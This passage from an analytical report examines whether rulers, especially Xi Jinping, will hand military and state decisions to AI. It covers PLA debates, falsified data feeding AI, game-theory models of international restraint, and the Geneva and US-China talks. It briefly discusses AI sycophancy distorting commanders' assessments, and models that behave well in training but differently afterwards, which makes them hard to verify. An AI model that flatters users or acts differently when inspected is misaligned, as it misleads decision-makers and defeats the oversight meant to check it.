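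The usual justification was that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. Arguments about the battlefield and the chain of command outnumbered arguments about party control by well over 20 to one. Lim warns against reading too much into this ratio, because professional officers can defend their own standing by praising the human commander, and both political leaders and algorithms may threaten that standing. *PLA Daily* is an official newspaper and prints only what the institution authorises, so its articles reveal little about what officers or Xi privately believe.

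Lim contrasts these articles with an analysis of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests, which Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul published in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026. They concluded that China's leaders may want AI decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. According to Lim, there is almost no support in the newspaper for using AI as a substitute in this way, so if Xi is pursuing it, he is going against the army's stated position.

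The link between the purges and AI is plausible, but it rests on an inference about Xi's motives. In 2017 he urged the armed forces to adopt AI faster, which rivalry with the United States would explain even if he trusted his generals. The American government has also pushed its forces to adopt AI, without a purge on this scale. Outsiders don't know why Zhang and Liu were purged, though some analysts think they disagreed with Xi about how fast the army could modernise. Distrust might better explain which AI systems China wants most, since a leader who trusted his staff officers would need software to advise him on their work less.

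Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, makes a similar but more cautious prediction. She writes that if corruption continues among senior officers, China's leaders could seek AI-enabled command to get around possible disloyalty. She considers such systems a distant prospect because Chinese researchers cite bias, unreliability, political risk and a shortage of trustworthy data and talent as obstacles.

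### Faster orders from the centre

Western armies teach mission command, in which a superior sets the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Chinese doctrine also prescribes this, but Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, finds that Xi's concentration of power works against it. Officers at every level pass responsibility upwards, much as Saddam's commanders referred their decisions to Baghdad. Chinese military writers had complained for years that their commanders could not judge a situation, understand orders from above or deal with the unexpected, three of the failings on their list of "five incapables".

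AI could help with these weaknesses by giving junior commanders enough information to act alone, or by giving the centre enough information to direct them. Mayer reads a 2020 textbook from China's National Defence University, *Science of Military Strategy*, as favouring central direction, with AI speeding up decisions at the top and letting senior leaders watch operations in detail. Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, describes more of a balance, with unified command at the strategic level and some recognition that commanders must use their own initiative on a confusing battlefield. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody has seen which approach its officers would follow in combat.

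If Xi used AI to direct his officers centrally, his formal authority over them would grow. But the more decisions the system sent him, the smaller the share he could examine before approving them, so he could end up with less real authority than a leader who delegated more to people he trusted.

Chinese researchers have built an AI commander, and the army has kept it in a laboratory. According to Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, the program runs at the Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang and has supreme command in large computer war games. Its designers gave it the experience, habits of thought and flaws of human commanders. Outside the laboratory, only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the army, under the principle that "the Party commands the gun", but front-line units, including drones and robotic dogs, have received more freedom to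 move and fire.

This division supports the claim that rulers will delegate shooting before they delegate command. But the principle mainly protects against generals. An AI commander that answered only to Xi would violate the principle's wording but might serve its purpose better than any human general. An army would also develop such a system in a laboratory before using it.

### Why bad news doesn't reach the machine

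Dictators find it hard to learn what is going on in their own countries, and the steps that insulate them can also leave them less informed. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, so he can't distinguish his supporters from people hiding their opinions. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2023) models how this gets worse over time. Repression protects a ruler for now but leaves him worse off if he ever loses power, so he appoints loyal people instead of competent ones and makes worse decisions. Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* gives Nicholas II's entry into the First World War and Saddam's invasion of Kuwait as examples of such decisions.

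Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that machine learning appeals to autocrats because it seems to replace the feedback that democratic leaders get from elections and open debate. It promises to show a ruler whether his subjects are content. But the software learns from data that his own system has already distorted. Farrell and his co-authors expect it to reinforce the regime's ideology and fantasies, and the bias would be especially hard for the people at the top to see.

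This could happen to an army. Suppose 60 of its 100 brigades are ready for war and report it truthfully. Another 30 are not ready but claim to be, because their commanders have seen officers punished for admitting failure. The ruler hears that 90 are ready. His staff train an AI system on the reports, including their false figures for fuel and training hours, and its estimate is also 90. If he thinks he needs 80 brigades for an invasion, he may invade with only 60 ready.

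The system could also make the reports worse by helping the ruler punish the last commanders who tell him the truth. It shows the ten honest commanders as the army's ten failures, and he replaces them. If eight of their successors lie the next year, the reported total rises to 98 although no brigade has improved.

The frightened officers would then hold some of the real authority over the invasion, because the ruler chose war based on what they wrote. Yet he might have installed the system to depend on them less.

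In about 57,000 *PLA Daily* articles, Lim found none that traced bad data for AI to officers' fear of a purge, though the newspaper's writers discuss both parts of this problem separately. Some 340 articles linked AI to the quality of its data, with the annual number rising from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. Others complained of "fabricated data", a phrase that appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. At the end of 2025, new disciplinary rules from the Central Military Commission condemned "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Lim allows that officers may understand the connection and be unable to print it, but then they can't openly discuss a remedy either.

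The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* raises the same worry about planning for a war over Taiwan. An army without recent combat experience relies heavily on simulations, and if those are built from censored reports, its leaders could come to believe that they would win. No outsider can check how much false reporting has entered Chinese military software, so this is a forecast of a likely weakness.

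In June 2026 a *PLA Daily* article warned of another way AI could mislead commanders. It called AI's tendency to agree with users, even when they are plainly wrong, a "severe threat", according to Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. A flattering system could distort its assessments to support a choice the commander has already made. The article attributed the tendency to how developers train AI, including their use of human feedback. An officer flatters his chief because he wants promotion or fears arrest, whereas a model may do so because earlier users rewarded agreement. A ruler who replaced officers with AI would remove the officers' motives but could still be flattered.

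Farrell and his co-authors wrote before ChatGPT appeared, so their argument needs some updating. Modern language models are trained on a huge range of text, some of it foreign, so they may provide information that no official would dare to report. But since 2023 Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Mayer expects the armed forces to apply political filters of their own. Xi could presumably order an unfiltered model for himself, but he would still have to ask it unwelcome questions, and it would depend on his officers for unpublished facts, such as whether a missile brigade has maintained its missiles.

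Sensors offer a better solution. Lim notes that systems for recognising targets or tracking submarines learn mostly from cameras and other instruments, so a false readiness report does them little harm. Likewise, the facial recognition software bought by China's police seems to have worked, even though officials there often hide bad news. A ruler could also use sensors to check his subordinates, by comparing a brigade's report with its vehicles' engine records.

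However, a ruler who uses AI to monitor his officials needs their cooperation, because they can switch it off. In 2019 the *South China Morning Post* reported that a Chinese system called Zero Trust had searched government databases for signs of corruption and had caught more than 8,000 officials. It covered only about 1% of the country, and several local governments had stopped using it.

Democratic governments have also fed computers doubtful reports. From 1967, American advisers in South Vietnam filled in monthly forms on how secure thousands of hamlets were, and a computer turned the forms into ratings. The ratings looked encouraging shortly before the communists' Tet Offensive of early 1968. But American journalists and senators could publicly dispute the official optimism, and many did. Democracies get false reports too, but more people can safely expose them.

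### Democracies at war and firms in a market

Democracies have delegated no fewer decisions about force than autocracies, which suggests that courts, legislatures and voters do not strongly restrain delegation. Horowitz, in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, says about 40 armed forces, including the American military, have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. In the recent wars in Ukraine and Iran, the side with elected leaders has used AI to find targets at least as eagerly as its enemy.

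Public opinion restrains governments less than surveys about "killer robots" might suggest. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons in the News* (2016) summarises Horowitz's finding that attitudes to autonomous weapons depend heavily on context, including whether the weapons protect the country's own troops and whether they work better than the alternatives. Both conditions are easier to meet in wartime, when soldiers are dying and the armed forces control much of the evidence about what works.

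Democracies have dropped other restraints in wartime. Their voters can punish a leader for losing as well as for breaking a rule. The United States signed a treaty in 1930 that barred submarines from sinking merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, it ordered its submarines to wage unrestricted war on Japanese shipping. According to a post on Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Alexander Downes found that democracies have been at least as likely as other states to target civilians, and perhaps more so, because they become desperate to win quickly.

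Peacetime restraints still matter because they affect what a country has ready when a war begins. Courts and legislators can also make a government reveal what it has delegated. Americans learned about the dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its AI partly because the company could sue. A Chinese company that tried to keep such limits would have no comparable court to turn to.

Firms face the quickest punishment for falling behind, so their use of AI is a test of how strongly competition forces delegation. In September 2023 fewer than 4% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. Two years later about 10% did. The Bureau then began to ask about AI in any business function, and nearly a fifth of firms said yes. These figures count small and large firms equally, and large firms in fields such as software use AI far more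 than average. Still, about four in five firms reported no AI use despite the risk of bankruptcy.

Using AI also means giving up much less control than delegating to it. A shop owner who asks a chatbot to improve an advertisement counts as a user but has given up no decision. Firms have delegated fully in areas such as high-speed trading because, as with the Phalanx gun, people are too slow and each decision is narrow. In markets that move at ordinary speed, managers seem able to delay for years, perhaps because their competitors are delaying too.

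### Regime type or foreign threat?

Research on the spread of drones comes closest to a statistical test. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, assembled the first systematic data on which countries sought drones. States with territorial disputes or a terrorist threat were more likely to seek them, though threats did not explain the whole pattern. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) studied armed drones from 1994 to 2019 and found that both security threats and regime type mattered.

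Until 2010, regime type made no significant difference to which countries pursued armed drones. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to obtain them, which Horowitz and colleagues attribute to China's entry into the export market. This suggests that many autocracies had wanted armed drones earlier but had no seller. Regime type may therefore have affected who could buy the weapons more than who wanted them.

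People flew most of these drones remotely, so the studies measure interest in a new weapon and provide little evidence about interest in delegating decisions. Nobody has comparable data on how much authority armies have given to AI, and armies would probably not answer a survey honestly.

The Korean peninsula allows a rough comparison, because two very different regimes have faced each other there since 1953. South Korea, a democracy, developed the SGR-A1, a semi-autonomous sentry gun, to guard the border. North Korea's leaders can ignore hunger at home, but in March 2025 Kim Jong Un watched tests of attack drones that state media said used AI, and he called for unmanned weapons and AI to be top priorities in modernising the armed forces. Outsiders can't confirm what those drones can do, but Kim's interest in them suggests that a ruler insulated from his own people can still feel pressure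 from abroad.

Foreign threat seems to predict better than regime type how far and how fast armed forces will hand targeting to AI. The evidence is a modest set of drone statistics and a few cases. The cases agree fairly well, since threatened democracies and autocracies have both moved quickly. Threat is a much weaker predictor of how rulers will use AI in government. The Emirates' AI cabinet adviser is hard to explain by a foreign enemy, and selectorate theory gives a better idea of which ministries a ruler will automate and which favours he will still hand out personally.

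Regime type probably matters more for what happens after delegation. An autocrat is more likely to set up the systems so that he personally controls them, and his subordinates are less likely to tell him that the systems are failing. He may also take longer to correct a mistake, because the people who would have complained have left or learned to keep quiet.

An insulated ruler with no strong enemy could probably keep people in command for a long time, though the country would be poorer and worse run as a result. Few such rulers govern states that lead in AI. The United States and China have the strongest AI industries, and each is the other's main military rival. Xi is far better protected from voters and judges than an American president is, but he is still exposed to advances in the American armed forces.

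## Can the few people in command agree to hold back?

An American president and a Chinese leader each have a reason to hand more decisions to AI because the other might do so first. If both held back, they could keep people in command without falling behind. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that they could agree to this fairly easily because few states and few large companies lead in AI, governments can regulate the companies, and truthful AI could help leaders coordinate. None of these leaders wants to lose control. They would also deal with each other for years, so anyone who broke a promise would face the consequences.

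Davidson also describes a fallback in case leaders fail to agree. They could shelter in bunkers while AI delegates compete on their behalf, then take over whatever the delegates had won. This works only if the delegates hand it over, so it would do little to reassure a ruler who doubts his AI.

### Why repeated dealings help

Davidson describes the leaders' problem as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory. In each period, each of two rulers either holds back, so that people keep command, or delegates to AI. The table shows, with invented numbers, what a ruler gains in one period.

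| | Rival holds back | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler holds back | R = 3 | 0 |
| Ruler delegates | T = 5 | P = 1 |

A ruler gains more by delegating, whatever the rival does. If the two face this choice only once, both will therefore delegate and get a payoff of 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

If they meet repeatedly, each can promise to hold back as long as the other does, and to delegate for good once the other cheats. Let δ be the weight a ruler puts on the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.8, a gain next year is worth 80% of the same gain now. The two choices are then worth:

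- Holding back forever: R + δR + δ²R + …, which equals R/(1 − δ)
- Cheating: T now and P in every later period, which equals T + δP/(1 − δ)

Holding back is worth at least as much as cheating if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which here is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. When δ is 0.8, for example, holding back is worth 15 and cheating is worth 9.

Most leaders probably care at least half as much about next year as about this one, so an agreement to hold back could last once both sides trust it. But if each side expects the other to delegate, both will, and neither can do better by holding back alone.

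### When nobody notices the cheating

The calculation assumes that the other ruler discovers the cheating by the next period. If it stays hidden for k periods, the cheater gains 5 in each of them before the punishment starts, and δ^k must be at least 0.5. For four periods, that means δ must be at least about 0.84.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which Russia did not admit until 1992. If cheating can stay hidden for 17 years and each period is a year, an agreement needs a δ of at least 0.96.

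A ruler's chance of staying in power limits how much weight he can put on the future. Suppose he cares only about his own time in office and is otherwise perfectly patient. If he has a 5% chance of losing power each year, roughly the risk Geddes and colleagues found for monarchs, his δ is 0.95, and he would keep an agreement even if cheating could stay hidden for 13 years. If the chance is 20%, the upper end of their range for military rulers, he would keep it only if cheating came to light within three years. An American president knows the latest date he can leave office, so one who cared only about his own term would have no reason to keep a promise in his last year.

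### When cheating once is enough

Punishment deters a cheater only if the other side can still punish him. If a ruler could win outright by delegating for a single period, he might gain 5 in every later period. That is worth more than 3 in every period, so no value of δ would deter him.

Even an uncertain chance of winning outright makes cheating more tempting. If that chance is w, rulers will hold back only if δ is at least 0.5/(1 − w). A 25% chance raises the minimum δ from 0.5 to about 0.67, and at 50% even the most patient ruler would cheat.

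Davidson's case therefore depends on how decisive a lead in AI would be. The war in Ukraine suggests that a lead in AI targeting is rarely decisive, because each army soon copies or jams what the other invents. A lead in AI that could disable a rival's nuclear forces would be far more decisive, and rulers might not know beforehand which kind of lead they faced.

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose keeping w low through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an arrangement in which states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI before it succeeded. To do this, they would have to notice the attempt in time.

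### Davidson's case against himself

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also contains Davidson's reasons for thinking that leaders might fail to cooperate:

- **Too many people.** Hundreds of company staff, officials and owners might have to agree. The checks and balances of a democracy make this harder.
- **Convenient beliefs.** People tend to adopt ideologies that make sense of what they are already doing. They might say that they don't care what happens in 20 years, or that AI systems deserve to inherit the world.
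- **Old grievances.** Each side may think the other has done such terrible things that it refuses even a deal that would benefit both.
- **Promises nobody can enforce.** The strongest way to make a promise binding might be to give AI full military power to enforce it, which people would be wary of doing.
- **No way to check.** A country can't easily tell whether another country's AI will keep to an agreement.

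Beliefs of this kind change the numbers in the model. A leader who stops caring about the distant future has a lower δ. A leader who thinks it is fine for AI to take over fears mutual delegation less, so his P rises towards 3 and the punishment no longer deters him.

A president who needs a legislature's consent will find it harder to sign an agreement than an autocrat, who needs fewer people to agree. But a rival has more reason to believe the president, because legislators, courts and journalists may expose him if he cheats.

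One of Kulveit's co-authors adds that leaders would have to decide how to share the gains from cooperation, and there is usually no obviously right way to do so. If China were behind in AI, for instance, it might think a freeze on military AI would keep it behind, while the United States might think equal limits would mean giving up its lead. Both countries could prefer some agreement to none and still never sign one.

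Davidson concedes that coordination might be hard, but he expects power to be concentrated in fewer hands than this story assumes, which would make agreement easier. He also finds it puzzling that Trump, Xi and the heads of the AI companies would fail to coordinate once they realised what was happening. The difficulty of verification makes this less puzzling, because leaders who all want an agreement can still refuse to rely on one they can't check.

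### Checking another country's AI

States have verified arms limits by measuring physical things. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that no comparable test exists for AI. Researchers can examine a model's inner workings, but not yet well enough to convince every expert. A model may also behave well in training and differently afterwards, so even a country that opened its systems to inspection might be unable to prove they were safe.

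Davidson describes a further difficulty with having one country's AI inspect another's. The inspecting AI would need all the training data and code to be sure that nobody had hidden or faked anything. The country being inspected would refuse, because that AI might pass its secrets home. It could rule this out only by inspecting the AI itself, and the inspecting country has the same reason to refuse.

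Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring the computing power that armed forces use to develop AI, because inspectors can measure it. They expect computing power to be a better guide to risk in military systems than in AI generally, but present this as a hypothesis for researchers to test. Monitoring would probably be more useful for limiting large strategic models than drones, because a drone can carry its computer on board, as did the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

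That drone also shows how hard it is to tell from physical evidence whether a person was in control. Ukrainian commanders judged it autonomous because it seemed to have no antenna, but finding one would not have proved that a person chose the target. An army can also use a software update to change how much a drone does by itself. Anews notes that public information doesn't always establish how much people were involved in a particular attack.

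It would be even harder to check whether a president decides for himself. An inspector could confirm that he signs all his orders without learning whether he understands them. His rival might learn more from ordinary spying than from any inspection.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Even if each state independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time. In practice, states bargain and follow their allies, but a few determined governments can still prevent an agreement.

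The review conference in December 2021 ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons because Russia, the United States and others opposed one. *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (News, 2021) reports that the talks continued with no concrete goal.

More groundwork had been done before the next review conference, which opened on 16 November 2026. On 4 September a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to turn these into a binding protocol, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) sets out. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations.

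About 100 countries supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and on the last night delegates argued for hours over a few words. The delegates settled on "develop" because some of them rejected "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

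The conference ended on 21 November. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. This goes further than the 2021 outcome because the talks now have an instrument to produce and a deadline. But it puts no limit on any army before 2028 and may not lead to one then.

The American position fits US policy on autonomous weapons, which doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Ukraine's position is more surprising, because the country is under more pressure to automate than almost any other. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or would accept one. Ukraine may have expected the rules not to restrict its interceptors, or it may have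 wanted limits on Russian drones even if the same limits applied to its own.

Supporters could write a treaty without the countries that object, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. The diplomats whom A News cited in 2021 thought this would achieve little if the countries that make autonomous weapons stayed out. An outside threat can also lead countries to abandon restraint. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

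The experts' draft addresses the problem of people who approve without deciding. Bode (2026), in a statement at UN exchanges on military AI in June, said that the draft's specific measures on human judgement and control seem designed to keep that control from becoming nominal. The officer with 20 seconds per target might not meet that standard. The standard would not apply to a president who adopted an AI's war plan after a short briefing, because the talks are about weapons.

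### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, so a few states can't block them, but its disarmament resolutions aren't binding. In December 2025 it demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear weapons command systems, including those that use AI. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions.

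Six of the nine countries that voted against have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The United States, Britain and France have made their own promises to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Russia says human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. These four may have objected to the wording, which covers whole command systems and calls for the elimination of nuclear weapons, or they may not have wanted other countries to set the terms. Whatever their reasons, they prefer statements they can interpret themselves.

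Another resolution, which arranged informal exchanges on military AI, passed by 167 votes to five. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it, although it committed them only to more discussion. In October 2026, 163 states supported a committee resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to the Red Cross. Only about 100 wanted binding rules in Geneva a month later, so fewer governments would accept limits than a large vote in New York suggests.

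### Washington and Beijing

Davidson's argument is mainly about a few leaders, so talks between the United States and China test it better than a conference of 128 states. After Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

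They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue had begun. Sputnik said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". That is close to what Davidson would want leaders to discuss. But each government would be free to ignore those practices, and Bessent announced no limit on what either may delegate.

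He had earlier suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside governments, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Leaders can agree fairly easily on such dangers, because the dangers threaten both governments and neither gains by ignoring them. Limits on their own armies are harder to agree on, because each government would gain if only the other kept to them.

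The incident channel could still make restraint easier. If an AI system attacked a ship by mistake, a call might persuade the other government that nobody had ordered the attack. Fujimoto and Benz warn that the caller might be unable to explain why the system had failed or to promise that it wouldn't happen again. The channel would also be a poor way to detect cheating, since each side reports its own incidents.

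*Trust by Design?*, a December 2025 policy brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls for such confidence-building measures between the United States and China. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, nine years before the first treaties limiting the two countries' nuclear missiles and missile defences. US-China talks might likewise lead to limits later, but AI systems are changing much faster than missiles did.

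### The White House accord

Davidson also includes company heads among the few people. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

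The signing supports Davidson in one respect, since the heads of rival companies quickly reached an agreement. But the accord concerns how companies police themselves and doesn't restrict what the president may hand over to their AI systems. A ruler who wanted AI he could trust would welcome better controls at his suppliers.

| Measure | What it covers | Does it limit delegation by rulers? |
|---|---|---|
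| Geneva mandate, November 2026 | Weapons that choose their own targets | Not yet. Binding rules could limit what armies delegate, but not strategy or administration |
| UN resolution on nuclear command, 2025 | Human control of nuclear command systems | It asks them to keep control but binds nobody |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, as a promise that neither side can check |
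| US-China dialogue, 2026 | Risks, testing and serious incidents | No |
| White House accord, 2026 | Companies' internal controls and audits | No |

### Asking the enemy to keep people in command

Fujimoto and Benz propose that the best form of arms control might be for each country to insist that its adversaries keep human control of their armed forces. They reason that an autonomous system pursuing military goals without compassion would be more dangerous than human enemies whom nobody trusts. They raise this as a possibility in a position paper and do not test or model it.

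The demand is easy to make, since every ruler in a prisoner's dilemma wants his rival to hold back, but it is hard for him to accept the same limit. The proposal helps most if it persuades leaders that two automated armies could start a war that neither government wanted, because mutual delegation would then look much worse to both. If P, the model's payoff for mutual delegation, fell from 1 to −3, the weight that rulers must place on the future to sustain restraint would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

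A ruler also has a selfish reason to want his rival to keep human soldiers, who can refuse orders, overthrow their ruler or make him so nervous that he weakens his own army. But the rival knows this too, and may want AI precisely to escape that danger. An agreement to keep human soldiers would require both rulers to stay vulnerable to their own generals.

Formal human control would not be enough, either. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, argues that a human in the loop doesn't remove the dangers of AI weapons. If an enemy's officers approved whatever their software recommended, a ruler would gain little from knowing that the officers were there.

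### Does fear make restraint easier?

A ruler's fear for his own position can help or hinder an agreement, depending on whether he fears the AI system or his own officers. If he thinks the system might betray him, delegating is worth less to him, whatever his rival does. If he thinks it will protect him from his officers, delegating is worth more. The table adjusts the earlier numbers by these amounts and assumes that his rival would notice cheating by the next period.

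| What the ruler believes | T | R | P | Weight on the future needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't affect his own safety | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AI is a danger to him, worth −1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| AI protects him, worth +1 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 |
| AI protects him well, worth +2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | No weight is enough |

If AI seemed dangerous enough, worth −2 or worse, he would gain nothing by cheating and would hold back without any agreement. This may be why leaders find it easy to promise human control of nuclear launch. Few of them want to delegate that decision in peacetime, so they give up little by making the promise and have little reason to break it.

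At the other end, an autocrat who wants machines to replace disloyal officers loses nothing if both sides delegate, so the threat that his rival will delegate too doesn't deter him. He may also expect to lose power soon, which lowers his δ when holding back requires a higher one. Fear therefore helps sustain limits where rulers distrust machines more than their subordinates, and undermines limits where they distrust their subordinates more.

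Fear also affects what a ruler will let inspectors see. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that openness about military systems can expose weaknesses to an enemy. If a ruler relies on AI for his own protection, a rival at home could use the same information to subvert his guard. He might accept foreign inspectors at a drone factory, but he would be very unlikely to let them examine the system that selects which of his generals to watch.
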